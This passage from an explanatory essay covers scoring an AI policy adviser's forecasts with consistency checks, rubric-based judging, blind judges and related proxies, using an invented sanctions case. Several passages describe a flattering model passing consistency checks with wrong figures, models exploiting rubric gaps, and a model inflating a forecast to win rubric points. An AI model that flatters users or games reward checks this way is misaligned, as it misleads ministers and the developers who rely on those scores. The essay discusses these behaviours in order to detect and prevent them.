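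Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models tend to have more of both. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency can therefore help people choose between models even if it isn't a good training target. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

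A model can pass consistency checks with forecasts that are wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies several of the checks. On the sanctions, a flattering model could satisfy all of them by giving a 70% chance of talks, a 30% chance of no talks, a 50% chance of a settlement if talks happen, and a 35% chance of both talks and a settlement. No opponent could make a guaranteed profit by betting against these figures, although the evidence supports only a 30% chance of talks.

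Removing a contradiction can make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that talks will happen, but when asked the opposite question, gives a 30% chance that they won't. The second answer implies a 70% chance of talks, so averaging the two gives 50%. If one of the original answers was correct, averaging moves it 20 points off, because logic alone doesn't show which answer to trust.

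The checks don't refer to the user, so they neither reward nor punish deference. Developers could add a check for deference by giving the adviser identical evidence and asking for the same forecast twice, once for a minister who hopes for talks and once for a minister who hopes to avoid them. If the ministers' hopes reveal nothing about the rival, the two forecasts should match, and any gap between them measures flattery. A gap can be justified if the ministers instead say what they think will happen, because their opinions may be informative.

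### Judging the reasoning

The last of these proxies is a judgement of how well the adviser reasoned. There is evidence from human forecasters on whether this is a good substitute for scoring accuracy. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped other people to forecast. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

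For an adviser, this suggests using outcomes wherever they exist and judging the reasoning as well, since a minister also has to learn something from the briefing. For a language model, developers usually write the standard of good reasoning as a rubric, a list of points for which a judge gives credit. A rubric for the settlement forecast might ask whether the answer:

- gives the number of similar past cases and how many ended in a settlement;
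- presents the strongest evidence against its own conclusion;
- compares the chance of a settlement with and without sanctions;
- names an event that would change the forecast, and by how much.

These points encourage useful habits, but a model can earn them and still mislead. In the earlier invented record of talks after sanctions, 6 of 20 rounds succeeded, or 30%. Suppose that five of the seven rounds against governments with falling reserves succeeded, or 71%. A model that cited only those seven would still get the point for giving a base rate. The rubric could require the count for all past rounds before any smaller group, so that readers could at least see that the model had picked a subset.

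A model can learn to exploit such gaps during training, as happened with the weaker checker in the earlier experiments on medical and scientific checklists. An AI judge that ignores results can also favor fluent writing, as apparently happened in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*.

Developers can keep the minister's preferences from influencing the judge by hiding them. They would have to delete the minister's message and use another program to remove phrases from the answer that reveal the minister's view, such as opening praise for the minister's insight. The judge must still see any real evidence the minister supplied, or a justified change of forecast would look groundless. Developers could present that evidence as a note from an unnamed source.

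Even when the user's view is hidden, a judge's own views can bias the score. A judge who already thinks that sanctions work will find arguments for them more convincing. Developers could test for this by reversing an answer's conclusion, keeping the quality of its evidence the same, and checking whether the score changes.

They could also test the rubric on several hundred questions that resolve within months, comparing scores on each rubric point with Brier scores and dropping the points that don't correlate with better forecasts. High scores on the remaining points would be some evidence of good judgement. Those points might still fail on ten-year questions, where different habits could be useful, but there would be more reason to trust them than a rubric that nobody has compared with any outcome.

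### Which signal for which part of the advice

The proxies differ in what they cost and in how the user's view can reach them.

| Proxy | Delay | Main cost | Link to the eventual truth | Exposure to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicators | Months | Interviews and careful questions | Good if the tree's conditional estimates are right | Moderate, through whoever sets those estimates |
| Market prices | None once a market exists | Low for existing markets | Good on busy short-range markets, weaker at long range | Low, except through public statements and thin markets |
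| Reciprocal scoring | Days or weeks | Two teams of skilled forecasters | Depends on the teams' skill and on errors they don't share | Moderate, high if the teams know the minister's view |
| Surrogate scoring | Until the substitute arrives | Many questions and known error rates | Exact on average if the error rates are right | Low for outside sources, high for the ministry's own |
| Consistency checks | None | Several extra questions per forecast | Weak, since consistent forecasts can all be wrong | Low, but they don't detect consistent flattery |
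| Blind judging of reasoning | Seconds for a model, days for experts | Writing and testing the rubric | Uncertain until compared with outcomes | Moderate, through tone and the judge's own opinions |

Developers can score the different kinds of statement in a sanctions briefing in different ways. A fact-checker can verify claims about reserves and exports, and a checklist can catch omissions such as a missing ally. Developers can give the forecast of talks within six months a Brier score once the outcome is known. For the ten-year settlement, a tree with branches set by people on both sides of the policy could supply an early target, and a blind panel could give a second opinion. Consistency checks could then reject sets of forecasts that contradict each other, with no reward to the model for passing.

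The recommendation has to be scored differently because it depends on what the minister values. With the values assumed earlier, sanctions are worth imposing only if talks have more than a 50% chance. A program can check whether the recommendation follows from these values and the briefing's own forecast. If the forecast is 30%, a recommendation to impose sanctions fails. A blind judge could assess the rest, such as whether the briefing considered a trade offer. The minister's wishes should inform the recommendation, provided they are stated as values and do not affect the forecast.

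If all these scores were added together, the model could make up for a worse score on one part of the briefing with a better score on another. Suppose the chance of talks is 30%. Forecasting 70% instead would lose the model 0.16 Brier points on average. But if the judge's rubric has four points worth 0.25 each, and the higher forecast makes the recommendation sound decisive enough to win one more of them, the model's total score rises. Developers could prevent this by training the forecaster separately and freezing its figures before the adviser writes. The judge's reward would then apply only to the text around those figures, and the adviser would have to argue its case using the 30% forecast.
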